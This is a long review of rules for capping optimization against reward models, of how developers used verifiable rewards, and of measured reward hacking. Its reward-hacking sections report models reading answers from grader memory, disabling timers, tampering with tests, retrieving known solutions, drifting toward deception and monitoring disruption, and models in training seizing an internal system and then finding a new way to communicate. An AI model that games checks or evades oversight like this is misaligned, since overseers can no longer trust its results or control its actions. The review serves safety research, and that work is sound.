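Developers choose a stopping rule or a KL budget for a particular reward model. When they replace that model with a better one, they can keep the limit (a fixed cap) or raise it in line with the measured improvement (a reliability-indexed cap). An indexed cap lets them use more of the improvement, but it depends on measuring that improvement accurately.

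### Setting the cap from measured reliability

Jeremy Gillen argued for an indexed cap in 2023. To choose a quantilizer's q from the bound on hidden loss, designers need to know how much loss ordinary behaviour causes and how much they can accept, and Gillen pointed out that they usually know neither. They can measure how well a proxy predicts the value of ordinary plans, though, and Gillen's rule derives the limit from that:

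1. The system learns, for example from plans that people have rated, a probability distribution over the true value of each plan instead of a single score.
2. The designers test these predictions on ordinary plans that they kept out of training. The loss on a plan is −log of the probability density that the system gave to its true value, so confident mistakes cost the most. From the results, the designers calculate an upper limit B on the average loss over ordinary plans, known as a generalization bound.
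3. Selection can multiply the average of any non-negative quantity by at most 1/q, as in the quantilizer bound. This loss can be negative, so the designers first add a constant m. After selection, the average of loss plus m is at most (B + m)/q.
4. Many ways of assigning true values to plans fit within this limit. The system chooses the mix of plans with the best average value under the least favourable assignment.

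A more reliable proxy lowers B, which rules out some unfavourable assignments and lets the system select more strongly. If the predictions are too noisy among the highest-scoring plans, the rule excludes those plans.

When the designers know only that the average gap between proxy and true value is at most k on ordinary plans, the rule always produces a quantilizer. If proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the example for Carey's problem, the guaranteed true value is again 1 − q/2 − k/q, where k/q is now the upper bound on the gap after selection. This guarantee is highest at q = √(2k). If a better proxy cuts k from 0.02 to 0.005, the best q falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

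| | Guarantee if k = 0.005 | Guarantee if k is still 0.02 | Ceiling on hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap raised (q = 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 10 × C |
| Cap held (q = 0.2) | 0.875 | 0.80 | 5 × C |

The old proxy guaranteed 0.80. In this example, Gillen's rule uses only part of the improvement to raise performance, because the limit on the gap still halves, from 0.1 to 0.05. But holding the cap achieves three-quarters of the increase in the guarantee. Raising it adds 0.025 if the measurement is right and loses 0.05 if it is wrong, so raising it is worthwhile only if the developer is more than two-thirds sure that the measurement is right.

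A cautious estimate of k would restrain the system somewhat. Gillen cites a theoretical bound that put an image classifier's error at about 16% when its estimated true error was 1.8%. If k is set ten times too high, q is about three times too high, and the system selects much less than it safely could.

A commenter objected that the rule limits the damage from Goodhart's law without removing it, and that operators would always be tempted to let the system optimize a little more. Each small increase would do little damage, and operators would recognize the danger point only after passing it. Gillen replied that the damage should stay constant as the proxy improves and optimization rises with it. Gillen agreed about the temptation but hoped people would be less inclined to meddle with a value of q that came from theory than with one picked by hand.

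The first reply covers only errors that the test can detect. For harm that neither the proxy nor the test counts, the ceiling in the table doubles. A formula also mostly moves the temptation to the inputs. A team that wants q = 0.1 can argue that k is 0.005 instead of arguing for q = 0.1 directly.

The *AISC team report*, from a 2023 AI Safety Camp project on soft optimization, explains why the measurement matters so much. A system with exactly the right beliefs about its proxy's errors would need no cap, because it would already discount suspiciously high scores and could choose whatever had the highest expected true reward. In practice, those beliefs are approximations, so a system that maximizes according to them is optimizing a second proxy, and Goodhart's law applies again.

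### What a closer correlation allows

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measure a proxy's reliability by its correlation r with the true reward under a reference policy. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But cars trained to maximize it block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic moving while preventing other cars from joining.

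Their theorem covers any policy π that never does anything the reference policy π₀ would never do:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})}\right)$$

R is the true reward and R̃ is the proxy. J is a policy's average reward, with later steps discounted. Each σ is a standard deviation under the reference policy, and μ is how often a policy takes each action in each situation. In words, the true reward improves by at least the proxy's improvement minus a deduction for divergence, all divided by r.

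If r rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the factor √(1 − r²) falls from 0.6 to 0.44, so the deduction shrinks by 27% at the same divergence. The table shows the effect for a quantilizer that chooses among single answers with normally distributed proxy scores. Its χ² divergence is 1/q − 1. Gains are in standard deviations of true reward. The fifth column assumes that proxy and true reward are jointly normal, which makes the proxy's errors harmless noise.

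| | r | Share kept (q) | χ² | Gain if errors are harmless | Guaranteed gain | Ceiling on hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old proxy | 0.8 | 30% | 2.3 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 3.3 × C |
| New, cap held | 0.9 | 30% | 2.3 | 1.04 | 0.55 | 3.3 × C |
| New, best guarantee | 0.9 | 20% | 4 | 1.26 | 0.59 | 5 × C |
| New, old guarantee | 0.9 | 6.1% | 15.4 | 1.78 | 0.30 | 16 × C |

For the same guarantee, the better proxy permits more than six times the divergence. At the same divergence, it raises the guarantee from 0.30 to 0.55, 86% of the largest increase available. But holding the cap captures only 14% of the extra performance the developer could get by raising the cap until the guarantee fell back to 0.30. Holding the cap therefore sacrifices little for someone who mostly fears the worst case, but a lot for someone who thinks the proxy's errors are harmless.

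A lemma in Laidlaw and colleagues' paper shows that the guarantee is at most 0.5√χ² at r = 0.8 and 0.63√χ² at r = 0.9, so this limit is higher for the better proxy. The factor 1/r seems to imply the opposite, and their text describes the bound as decreasing in r. They also prove that at any correlation below 1, there are cases where both rewards could improve but the theorem can't guarantee any gain.

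In five test environments, training without any restraint left the true reward well below the reference policy's, while adding a χ² penalty of the kind the theorem suggests raised it above that level. The researchers reported results for the best penalty in each case, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward.

A developer who doesn't know the true reward has to estimate or choose r. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build directly on this work and optimize against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. Their bound is a little tighter (0.33 and 0.61 in the first two rows of the table), which hardly changes the comparison. They acknowledge that there is no principled method for selecting r. They tuned it by trying several values in each environment and keeping the one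 with the best worst-case result, so it no longer measures reliability. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control.

The estimate of the divergence can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method sometimes did things the reference policy never did, because the network that estimated the divergence had not trained long enough.

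### Why the measurement may be too optimistic

The theorem's guarantee depends on the exact correlation, including the contribution of very rare outputs, but developers have only a sample. Suppose they measure r = 0.9 on 10,000 outputs, but one output in 100,000 is a disaster that the proxy scores as ordinary and whose true reward is 300 standard deviations below average. Those disasters nearly double the variance of the true reward, so the real correlation is about 0.65, but there is a 90% chance that the sample contains none of them. At r = 0.65, the guaranteed gain from keeping 30% of outputs is about zero. If developers keep only 6.1%, the theorem allows the true reward to fall about 1.5 standard deviations below the reference policy's.

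Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version of this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They ask when a low average error in training guarantees low regret, meaning that the optimized policy's true reward is close to the best achievable. A small enough error guarantees this if the training data give every possible output some probability. But the required error shrinks with the probability of the rarest output, so it is unattainable for anything like a language model. For any fixed level of error, a guarantee is impossible whenever some bad policy relies on outputs that the data barely cover.

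Their example is a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in very many styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and at least one style will be almost absent from the data. If that style makes up a millionth of the data, a reward model can overrate it by the full range of the scale and add only a millionth of that range to its average error. Reducing the average error from 2% to 1% gives no information about such answers, but a cap indexed to average error would still rise.

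Fluri and colleagues extend the result to training with a KL penalty, so that kind of cap does not solve the problem. Limiting how much each output's probability can rise does help, since keeping 30% of outputs can make the emoji answer at most 3.3 times as common. Fluri and colleagues call their results weak evidence about current methods because the analysis is worst-case. It shows that a bad reward model could fit the data, but not that training tends to produce one.

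Developers also choose the proxy that tested best, which biases the measurement upwards. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and a standard error of 1 on each estimate, the winner's estimate is on average 0.85 too high. This overestimate shrinks as the options differ more, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction puts it at 0.54 when the true values are one standard error apart and 0.21 when they are two apart.

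Suppose a team trains ten equally good reward models and measures the accuracy of each with a standard error of one percentage point. On average, the highest-scoring one will appear about 1.5 points more accurate than it is, and a cap indexed to measured accuracy would allow harder optimization because of luck. Smith and Winkler recommend correcting this bias, known as the optimizer's curse, by shrinking the estimates with Bayesian methods. Retesting the winner on fresh data also removes the bias, so the curse is a good reason to retest before raising the cap, though only a weak argument against ever raising it.

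A test that measures the wrong thing is harder to fix. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports on eight reward models that scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on its benchmark. Language models trained against them by reinforcement learning all scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on later tests, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several other studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily yield stronger language models. A cap tied to a benchmark score could therefore rise even when the reward is no better for training, as with the judges whose accuracy rose while the stories produced by training against them got worse.

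Evaluators have the same weakness as reward models, because developers validated them on outputs produced at the old optimization strength. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's outputs becomes statistically inconsistent as training changes the policy, so more of the same data wouldn't correct it. Reweighting that data towards the current policy and retraining at intervals improved results in summarization and chat. Human raters and automated monitors have no equivalent correction, so someone has to check them again on the new outputs.

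Finally, a cap is easier to raise later than to lower. A team that waits a month can resume training from a saved version, and loses only a month of extra performance. If it raises the cap too far, it may find out only after the system has caused harm and users have come to depend on it. OpenAI was able to start withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because the model ran on its own servers and ordinary users could see the fault. A developer that had published the weights could not have recalled them. This argument supports waiting, but it weakens as evidence about the new reward comes in.

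### What a fixed cap gives up

Holding the cap has drawbacks, and some of them may affect safety. Gillen wanted soft optimization so that people could safely use a capable system to help with alignment research. If the cap makes the system too weak for that work, any harm the research would have prevented is a reason to raise the cap.

Forgone research is a good reason to raise caps on work that others can check easily and completely, but a poor reason to raise them everywhere. When answers are that easy to check, as formal proofs are, harder optimization mostly produces more answers that pass because they are correct. Much safety research can't be checked this way. An over-optimized assistant would produce persuasive but wrong arguments that a system is safe, and acting on one could be worse than having no assistant.

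A cap doesn't always reduce performance. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) had a small language model search for better sequences in a simulation of biomolecular design. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the simulation's constraints. Some capped versions did slightly better because they wasted fewer trials. But these caps were loose, allowing violations in over 60% of proposals, so the result doesn't show that a tight cap wouldn't reduce performance.

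A second objection is that a system can become more capable in ways the cap doesn't limit. Quantilizers and KL budgets limit change from a reference policy, so the new abilities that a stronger pretrained model brings to that reference policy don't count against the cap. Gillen's rough intuition is that a quantilizer with q = 0.001 over human actions is about as capable as the best person in a thousand. If a superhuman model replaces the human actions, the same q produces something far more capable.

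The criticism is right that a fixed cap doesn't guarantee a fixed level of safety. The ceiling on hidden loss is a multiple of C, the harm from the reference policy, and a new base model can change C in either direction. If C triples, keeping the old ceiling requires a cap one-third as large. The cap is still useful because it limits optimization against the reward, which selects for outputs that fool the reward model. Better pretraining doesn't in itself select for such outputs.

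Users may also move to systems with no cap. We can estimate the effect on total harm if we leave aside how rivals affect what a developer is willing to do. Suppose the ceilings from the correlation example are the actual harm, so that the developer's system causes 3.3 × C if the cap is held and 5 × C if it is raised a little, while a rival's system causes 16 × C. Holding the cap then reduces total harm unless more than about 13% of users leave because of it. That threshold is higher if the gap in harm between the two systems is smaller. Developers could compare it with their own figures for how many customers they lose when a competitor's model is slightly better, instead of assuming that everyone will leave.

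### Rules in between

A developer can use a stated fraction of each improvement in the reward to raise the cap. In the correlation example, the cap could go from 1.2 nats (30% kept) to 2.8 nats (6.1% kept) before the guarantee dropped back to its old level. Raising the cap by a quarter of that increase gives a q of 20%, which happens to give the best guarantee. Raising it by half gives a q of 13.5% and a guarantee of 0.56, marginally better than with the cap held. The gain if the errors are harmless is then 1.45 instead of 1.04, but the ceiling on hidden loss more than doubles, to 7.4 × C.

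On these numbers, a partial raise looks better than either extreme, provided r is 0.9. If r is 0.65, keeping 13.5% allows a fall of nearly half a standard deviation, while leaving the cap unchanged allows almost none. The fraction should therefore depend on how well the developer has tested for rare failures as well as on how much the average error fell.

Another rule is to raise the cap only after a fresh evaluation. The team trains a trial version at the proposed strength, keeps it away from users, and has people judge its outputs using tests that played no part in choosing the reward model. This addresses the optimizer's curse and the risk that evaluators validated at the old strength are unreliable at the new one. It can still miss harm that the judges don't recognize. If the team repeats the process, it should also decide where each round of training starts. *Reward Model Overoptimisation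 in Iterated RLHF* found that restarting from the original base policy each time was the most robust option, though it left less room for optimization.

Prinster and colleagues propose setting the cap from measured harm instead of the proxy's accuracy. The developer states a tolerable rate of harm, and the method limits how much more likely each output may become than under a policy already known to be safe. It estimates the harm at each possible limit by reweighting that policy's past outputs, and includes the next output in the estimate as if it will be as harmful as possible. The method starts from the lowest limit, works upwards, and stops before the first one whose estimated harm exceeds the tolerable rate. Picking the highest limit that appears safe would repeat the optimizer's curse, because it favours limits whose risk is underestimated by chance.

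That last precaution ties the cap to the amount of evidence. With 10,000 past outputs, no harm in any of them and a tolerance of one harmful output in a thousand, the method lets an output become roughly ten times as likely. Letting it become a hundred times as likely would take about 100,000 harmless outputs, however accurate the reward model was. The guarantee holds on average over the situations the system encounters, not in each one, and it no longer applies if those situations change. It also covers only recorded harm.

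Any rule that raises the cap in steps also needs an absolute maximum. If a team doubles the ceiling on hidden loss with each new reward model, ten models raise it about a thousandfold, even though each step looked modest. A developer could tie the working cap to measured reliability and keep a separate, fixed limit on how much more likely any output may become, based on the worst harm it thinks its tests could miss. A better score on the usual tests would then be a reason to raise the working cap, but not the fixed limit.

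## What developers have done with better rewards

The biggest recent improvement in rewards came when developers began checking whether an answer was correct instead of using a learned model to score how good it looked. They did this mainly for "reasoning" models, which write out long workings before they answer. The training reports from 2025 onward also record what happened to the limits on optimization, so this is the clearest real-world case of developers choosing how to use a better reward. However, they did not set it up as an experiment, and a lot else changed at the same time.

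### Rewards from tests and answer keys

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the model a reward of 1 if its final answer to a maths problem matches the answer key and −1 if it doesn't. The developers chose this simple reward because learned reward models often lead to reward hacking. They also rewrote the problems so that every answer was a whole number, because software that compares formulas makes mistakes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers also struggle to interpret units of measurement.

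The French company Mistral chose problems that a computer could grade to train its first reasoning model. *Magistral* (2025), its report on the model, describes cutting about 699,000 maths problems to 38,000. Mistral removed proofs and multi-part questions because they are hard to check, and then problems that were too easy or too hard. It also dropped problems where most of the model's attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key, since the key was then probably wrong. For programming problems, the code had to pass 20 randomly chosen tests.

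As training moves the policy away from ordinary answers, reward models become less reliable, but these "verifiable rewards" stay accurate. An answer key gives 42 the same mark however strange the working was, though it checks only whether the final number is right.

Developers get this accuracy by leaving almost everything else out of the reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, trained purely on rule-based rewards, mixed languages in its answers. DeepSeek added training on examples and preferences to fix this in the later R1 model. Mistral saw English, Chinese and Russian words in the same output. Leaving language consistency out of the reward was harmless and easy to spot, and Mistral fixed it by adding 0.1 to the reward when the problem, the working and the answer were all in one language.

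The omissions are more serious with coding agents. An agent can run commands, edit files and sometimes use the internet, but the tests check only its final code. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team reviewed the command logs of one of its agents during training. In 4.3% of attempts, the agent retrieved material that gave away the solution. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, so training rewarded looking up the answer. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed less often, but the team had already closed several known loopholes. The team also found tests that checked something unrelated to the task, and others that passed only if the agent reproduced a typo.

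### What happened to the limits

Several teams that adopted verifiable rewards dropped the KL penalty, which discourages a policy from moving away from the reference policy. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the most explicit argument for this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They reasoned that the penalty keeps a policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based checker's accuracy doesn't depend on staying in such a region. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference policy, and may improve performance. The researchers removed this limit on optimization because the reward had become more accurate.

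The argument is sound for whatever the checker checks. It doesn't cover hidden loss, because better grading of final answers doesn't reduce how large that loss can be.

ByteDance and Mistral gave a different reason for dropping the penalty. According to *DAPO*, the penalty is unnecessary because a reasoning model can move far from its starting point during training. *Magistral* adds that the model diverges substantially even with the penalty, which makes the compute needed to keep a reference copy hard to justify. This makes sense if the penalty is meant to improve performance, but if it is meant to limit harm, a large divergence despite the penalty would be a reason for a stricter limit.

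Neither report shows what effect removing the KL penalty had. ByteDance's model rose from 30% to 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, as the team added five other techniques one by one, but they didn't report a separate test of removing the penalty. Both teams also relaxed clipping, which limits how much a single update can change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). ByteDance's change lets a token with a probability of 1% rise to 1.28% in one update instead of 1.2%. Clipping can't replace a KL budget because it doesn't limit how much the model changes over many updates.

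The practice of training without a KL penalty has also spread to a case that the original argument doesn't cover. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes training a model this way to check mathematical proofs. Another language model provided the reward by giving the checker's work one of four scores. Such a judge can become less accurate on unfamiliar outputs, which is the problem the penalty was meant to address.

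Some teams kept the penalty. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that removing it suits models with no earlier fine-tuning, whereas NVIDIA started from a model that could already reason coherently. The company used the penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001, mainly to keep training stable and the outputs varied. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that the same tiny coefficient prevented this. In *APO* (2025), a model without the penalty learned a reasoning task faster but did worse on general benchmarks.

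A KL penalty coefficient of 0.0001 gives almost no protection against rare exploits. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the reference policy uses a particular exploit to cheat the checker once in a million attempts. Making that exploit certain adds 13.8 nats of KL divergence, so the penalty is 0.0014, or about 0.14% of the reward.

NVIDIA reported that even this small penalty eventually slowed learning. When progress stalled or validation scores fell, the company replaced the reference policy with a recent version of the trained model and continued training. It did this at least three times over eight successive runs. After each reset, the penalty measured only the drift since that reset, so nothing limited the total distance from the original model. The teams that kept the penalty and those that dropped it disagreed about how to train well, but none was trying to preserve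 a safety margin.

### The growth of reinforcement learning

Developers were also spending far more on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes in *How far can reasoning models scale* that OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as o1, which came out four months earlier. It estimates that this stage cost about $1 million for DeepSeek-R1, or 20% of the cost of pretraining. At that ratio, a fivefold increase would make reinforcement learning as expensive as pretraining.

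The figure was much lower for other models. It was below 1% for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and below 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, though both had first learned from reasoning examples that other models wrote. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that if the compute used for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with total training compute within about a year, and its growth would then slow to roughly fourfold a year.

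The public evidence for 2026 is mostly about developers' intentions. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, that the labs were "laser focused on scaling compute for RL" and that this was producing major capability gains. Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments, the tasks, tools and graders that models train in. Developers publish too little for anyone to calculate a growth rate from this evidence.

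More compute doesn't always mean harder optimization of any one reward. A developer who uses ten times the compute on ten times as many tasks may optimize no harder against each test. Money spent on environments can also pay for better tests. But NVIDIA deliberately used resets to train for longer on the same kinds of reward, and a greater variety of tasks probably can't fully explain the jump from o1 to o3.

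### Measured rates of reward hacking

In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found o3 cheating on its tests. When asked for a fast program, for example, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer in the grader's memory and returned it, after disabling the mechanism that timed the program. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one task, o3 eventually hacked in every run.

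METR suggests that hacking was more common on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function there, though the tasks were also harder and the set-up was different. METR found cases by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. People then reviewed the flagged cases. Each method missed cases that the other caught, so the true rates may be higher.

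Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped. On one task, it planned a hack in 80% of 20 attempts with the original instructions, and the rate was the same when the prompt said "Please do not cheat". When asked afterwards about one of its hacks, it answered all ten times that the plan went against the user's intentions.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models the same multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data or speeding up a program, and recorded whether they took shortcuts when an honest solution was available. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same pretrained model as R1-Zero but mainly on worked examples, had a rate of 0.6%. Every model cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, with Sonnet 4.5 rising to 1.8% and R1-Zero to 22.3%.

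Findings from 2026 include much higher figures. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI, collects several of them:

- METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack about 80% of the time on tasks from an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode.
- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a software benchmark. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.
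- On METR's main suite of software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same set-up.

Exploit rates also vary widely between models from the same company. In Thaman's benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 0.9% and its o3 had 11.8%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.8% and its Gemini 2.5 Pro had 4.6%.

These rates can't be read as a single trend. Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0% on Thaman's standard tasks, while its successor, Opus 4.6, had a rate of about 80% on MirrorCode. Much of that difference must come from the tests, though the newer model may also have been worse.

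Reward hacking can also affect how a model behaves outside the tests. In November 2025, Anthropic studied models that learned to hack during reinforcement learning in coding environments like those it uses for its products. Rogero reports that the models also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable worked better, though nobody fully understands why. The number of hacks is therefore an incomplete measure of harm, because the same hack can affect a model's other behaviour more or less badly depending on how its developers present the task.

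### Did optimization outrun the rewards?

On one reading of this record, developers used better rewards to optimize harder, and the failures shifted to behaviour the tests don't cover. The change in the kinds of failure fits this reading, since models stopped flattering a reward model and started searching for answer keys, editing graders and inventing results. Rogero also describes a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which o3 increasingly favoured the grader over human instructions as training progressed. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that models in training had taken control of an internal software system. It revoked their access, patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to use the same system to communicate.

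The other reading is that some developers improved their rewards faster than they increased optimization. Sonnet 4.5 completed 86.2% of Thaman's tasks with no recorded exploits, while o3 completed 87.9% with an exploit rate of 11.8%, so good performance on these tasks doesn't require cheating. Anthropic's exploit rate fell from 3.9% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0% with the later Sonnet 4.5, and the company probably didn't achieve this by training its models less. But a low rate supports this reading only if it comes from better graders, and it could also come from separate safety training or from a model recognizing that it's being tested.

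The best evidence comes from a Qwen Team experiment that changed little besides the reward. The team trained a coding agent with tests alone, and then with a monitor that read each command log and penalized known shortcuts. It compared the two on three software benchmarks. Each pass rate in the table is the sum of the team's figures for solutions with and without a flagged shortcut.

| | Passed the tests | Passed without a flagged shortcut | Passed with a flagged shortcut |
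|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 68.8% | 40.2% | 28.6% |
| Tests and monitor | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.6% |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the agent that cheated. Without the monitor, the share of honest solutions dropped sharply late in training while the pass rate could stay high. This resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with learned reward models, and shows that a reward from tests can have a turning point too. With the monitor, the drop didn't occur over the training the team measured. The experiment therefore supports both the reading that more optimization against the plain tests led to cheating and the reading that a better reward then prevented it.

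The Qwen Team's 0.6% figure is probably too low. The team counted shortcuts with the same monitor it had trained the agent to satisfy, so any shortcut the monitor missed was counted as an honest solution. METR warns that penalizing detected hacks encourages models to hack more subtly, and recommends fixing the flaw in the scoring function instead. The Qwen Team did keep adding new shortcuts to its monitor during training, because the agent kept finding them.

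### Why the causes are hard to separate

Developers usually change the pretrained model, the tasks, the graders, the amount of reinforcement learning and the safety training from one model to the next, and they publish details of few of these changes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly argues that published hacking rates don't separate the effect of model size from the effects of training, prompting, architecture and the mix of tasks.

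OpenAI used ten times as much compute for reasoning training on o3 as on o1, and the exploit rate in Thaman's benchmark rose from 6.8% to 11.8%. The increase looks like an effect of harder optimization, but o3 was also more capable, and OpenAI hasn't published how its tasks and graders changed. Thaman also warns that the order of models within the high-rate group is only a rough indication. DeepSeek's two models are easier to compare because they share an architecture and pretraining data, but everything after pretraining differed, including the reward and how hard DeepSeek optimized against it.

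Greater capability could be the cause instead, though the evidence is mixed. Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except for OpenAI's models. *SpecBench*, a benchmark of long coding tasks, found that more capable models generally hacked less.

To separate the effect of the new reward from the effect of stronger optimization, a developer would need to train the same starting model four times, using the old and new rewards at both the old optimization strength and a higher one. Someone would then have to look for cheating with checks that played no part in the training. The Qwen Team's comparison covers roughly half of this, because it changed the reward without also varying the optimization strength.

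### Whether anyone has held optimization fixed

No major developer appears to have said publicly that it improved a reward and then kept optimization at the same level to gain safety. The stated plans are to optimize further as rewards improve. *The Verification Horizon* argues that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as models improve, and presents each better checker as what allows the next stage of training. That policy uses every improvement for more training, though it also commits the developer to keep improving the checks.

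Thaman's benchmark gives some idea of what a developer could gain by improving the environment instead of training further. Thaman ran the same models, with no further training, in a version of the environment with protected grading files, stricter checks and less access to other files. These changes removed most of the known cheating, cutting the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models had not been trained against the stronger checks, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit would last under further optimization.

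A developer might have held optimization fixed without announcing it, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored the models. The companies could redact or anonymize that information, and could leave the project silently before approving any of it for release. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

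## Why competitors spend safety gains on performance

Developers who respond to a better reward specification by optimizing harder are taking more risk because training has become safer. Some economists think drivers do the same with better brakes. This is called risk compensation, and economists have studied it most closely in driving. If it is strong enough, a safety device lets people go faster but doesn't reduce how often they get hurt.

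### Evidence from drivers

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the safety devices required in American cars had not reduced road deaths. In his view, drivers who felt protected drove less carefully, so the devices saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) argue in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* that drivers value safety but also value what they call driving intensity, such as speeding and following other cars closely. An airbag makes every level of intensity safer. A driver can drive as before and keep the whole safety gain, speed up until the risk of injury returns to its earlier level, or do something in between. A developer with a better reward model has much the same choices, and theory can't predict which one people will make.

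Winston and colleagues studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on accidents or their severity, which the researchers took as a sign that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. This evidence is weak because the study didn't measure speed, and only 16 of the 646 accidents in the sample caused evident injury or worse. Engineers had expected early airbags to prevent about a fifth of injuries, which would be three at most in this sample.

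Other researchers have mostly found less compensation than Peltzman did. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but much less than the engineering benefits of the devices. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) found a sizeable effect but could not estimate it precisely.

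The evidence on seat belts is better. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) used American data from 1983 to 2019 and found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles. If belted drivers had become more reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died. Most versions of the analysis showed no such increase, though a few did, mainly ones that gave more weight to populous states. The evidence on bicycle helmets is similar. A 2023 review, *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, found that adjusting for possible risk compensation left the estimated benefit almost unchanged.

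People usually lose only part of a safety gain, though these studies don't support a single figure for how much. AI developers may well lose more, because optimizing harder may win them customers from a rival while other people bear much of the harm. A driver who speeds up, by comparison, saves a few minutes and personally bears much of the extra risk.

### The safety-performance tradeoff

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this difference in a 2022 working paper on safety-performance tradeoffs. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of the model with Trager, introduces it with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before.

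In the model, a curve called the frontier shows the best performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A developer that accepts a higher chance of disaster gets a more capable system if no disaster happens, much as investors accept risk for a higher expected return. The direct effect of a safety breakthrough is to move the curve, so that a system with the same performance is safer. But the breakthrough also makes more powerful systems less dangerous, so developers move along the curve towards them, and each has an extra reason to do so if its rivals might. This shift can cancel the entire safety gain.

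A simple contest, invented for illustration, shows how. Developers A and B choose optimization strengths x_A and x_B, and A wins the market with probability x_A/(x_A + x_B). If A wins, its system causes a disaster with probability kx_A, which wipes out its profit. The number k is the risk per unit of strength, and a better reward lowers it. With the prize set at 1, A maximizes

$$\frac{x_A}{x_A + x_B}\,(1 - k x_A)$$

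B faces the same problem, so both choose the same strength x. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{2x} = \frac{k}{1 - kx}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad kx = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The risk of disaster is one in three whatever k is. If a better reward halves k (from 1/30 to 1/60 in the table), both developers double their optimization strength and the risk stays the same.

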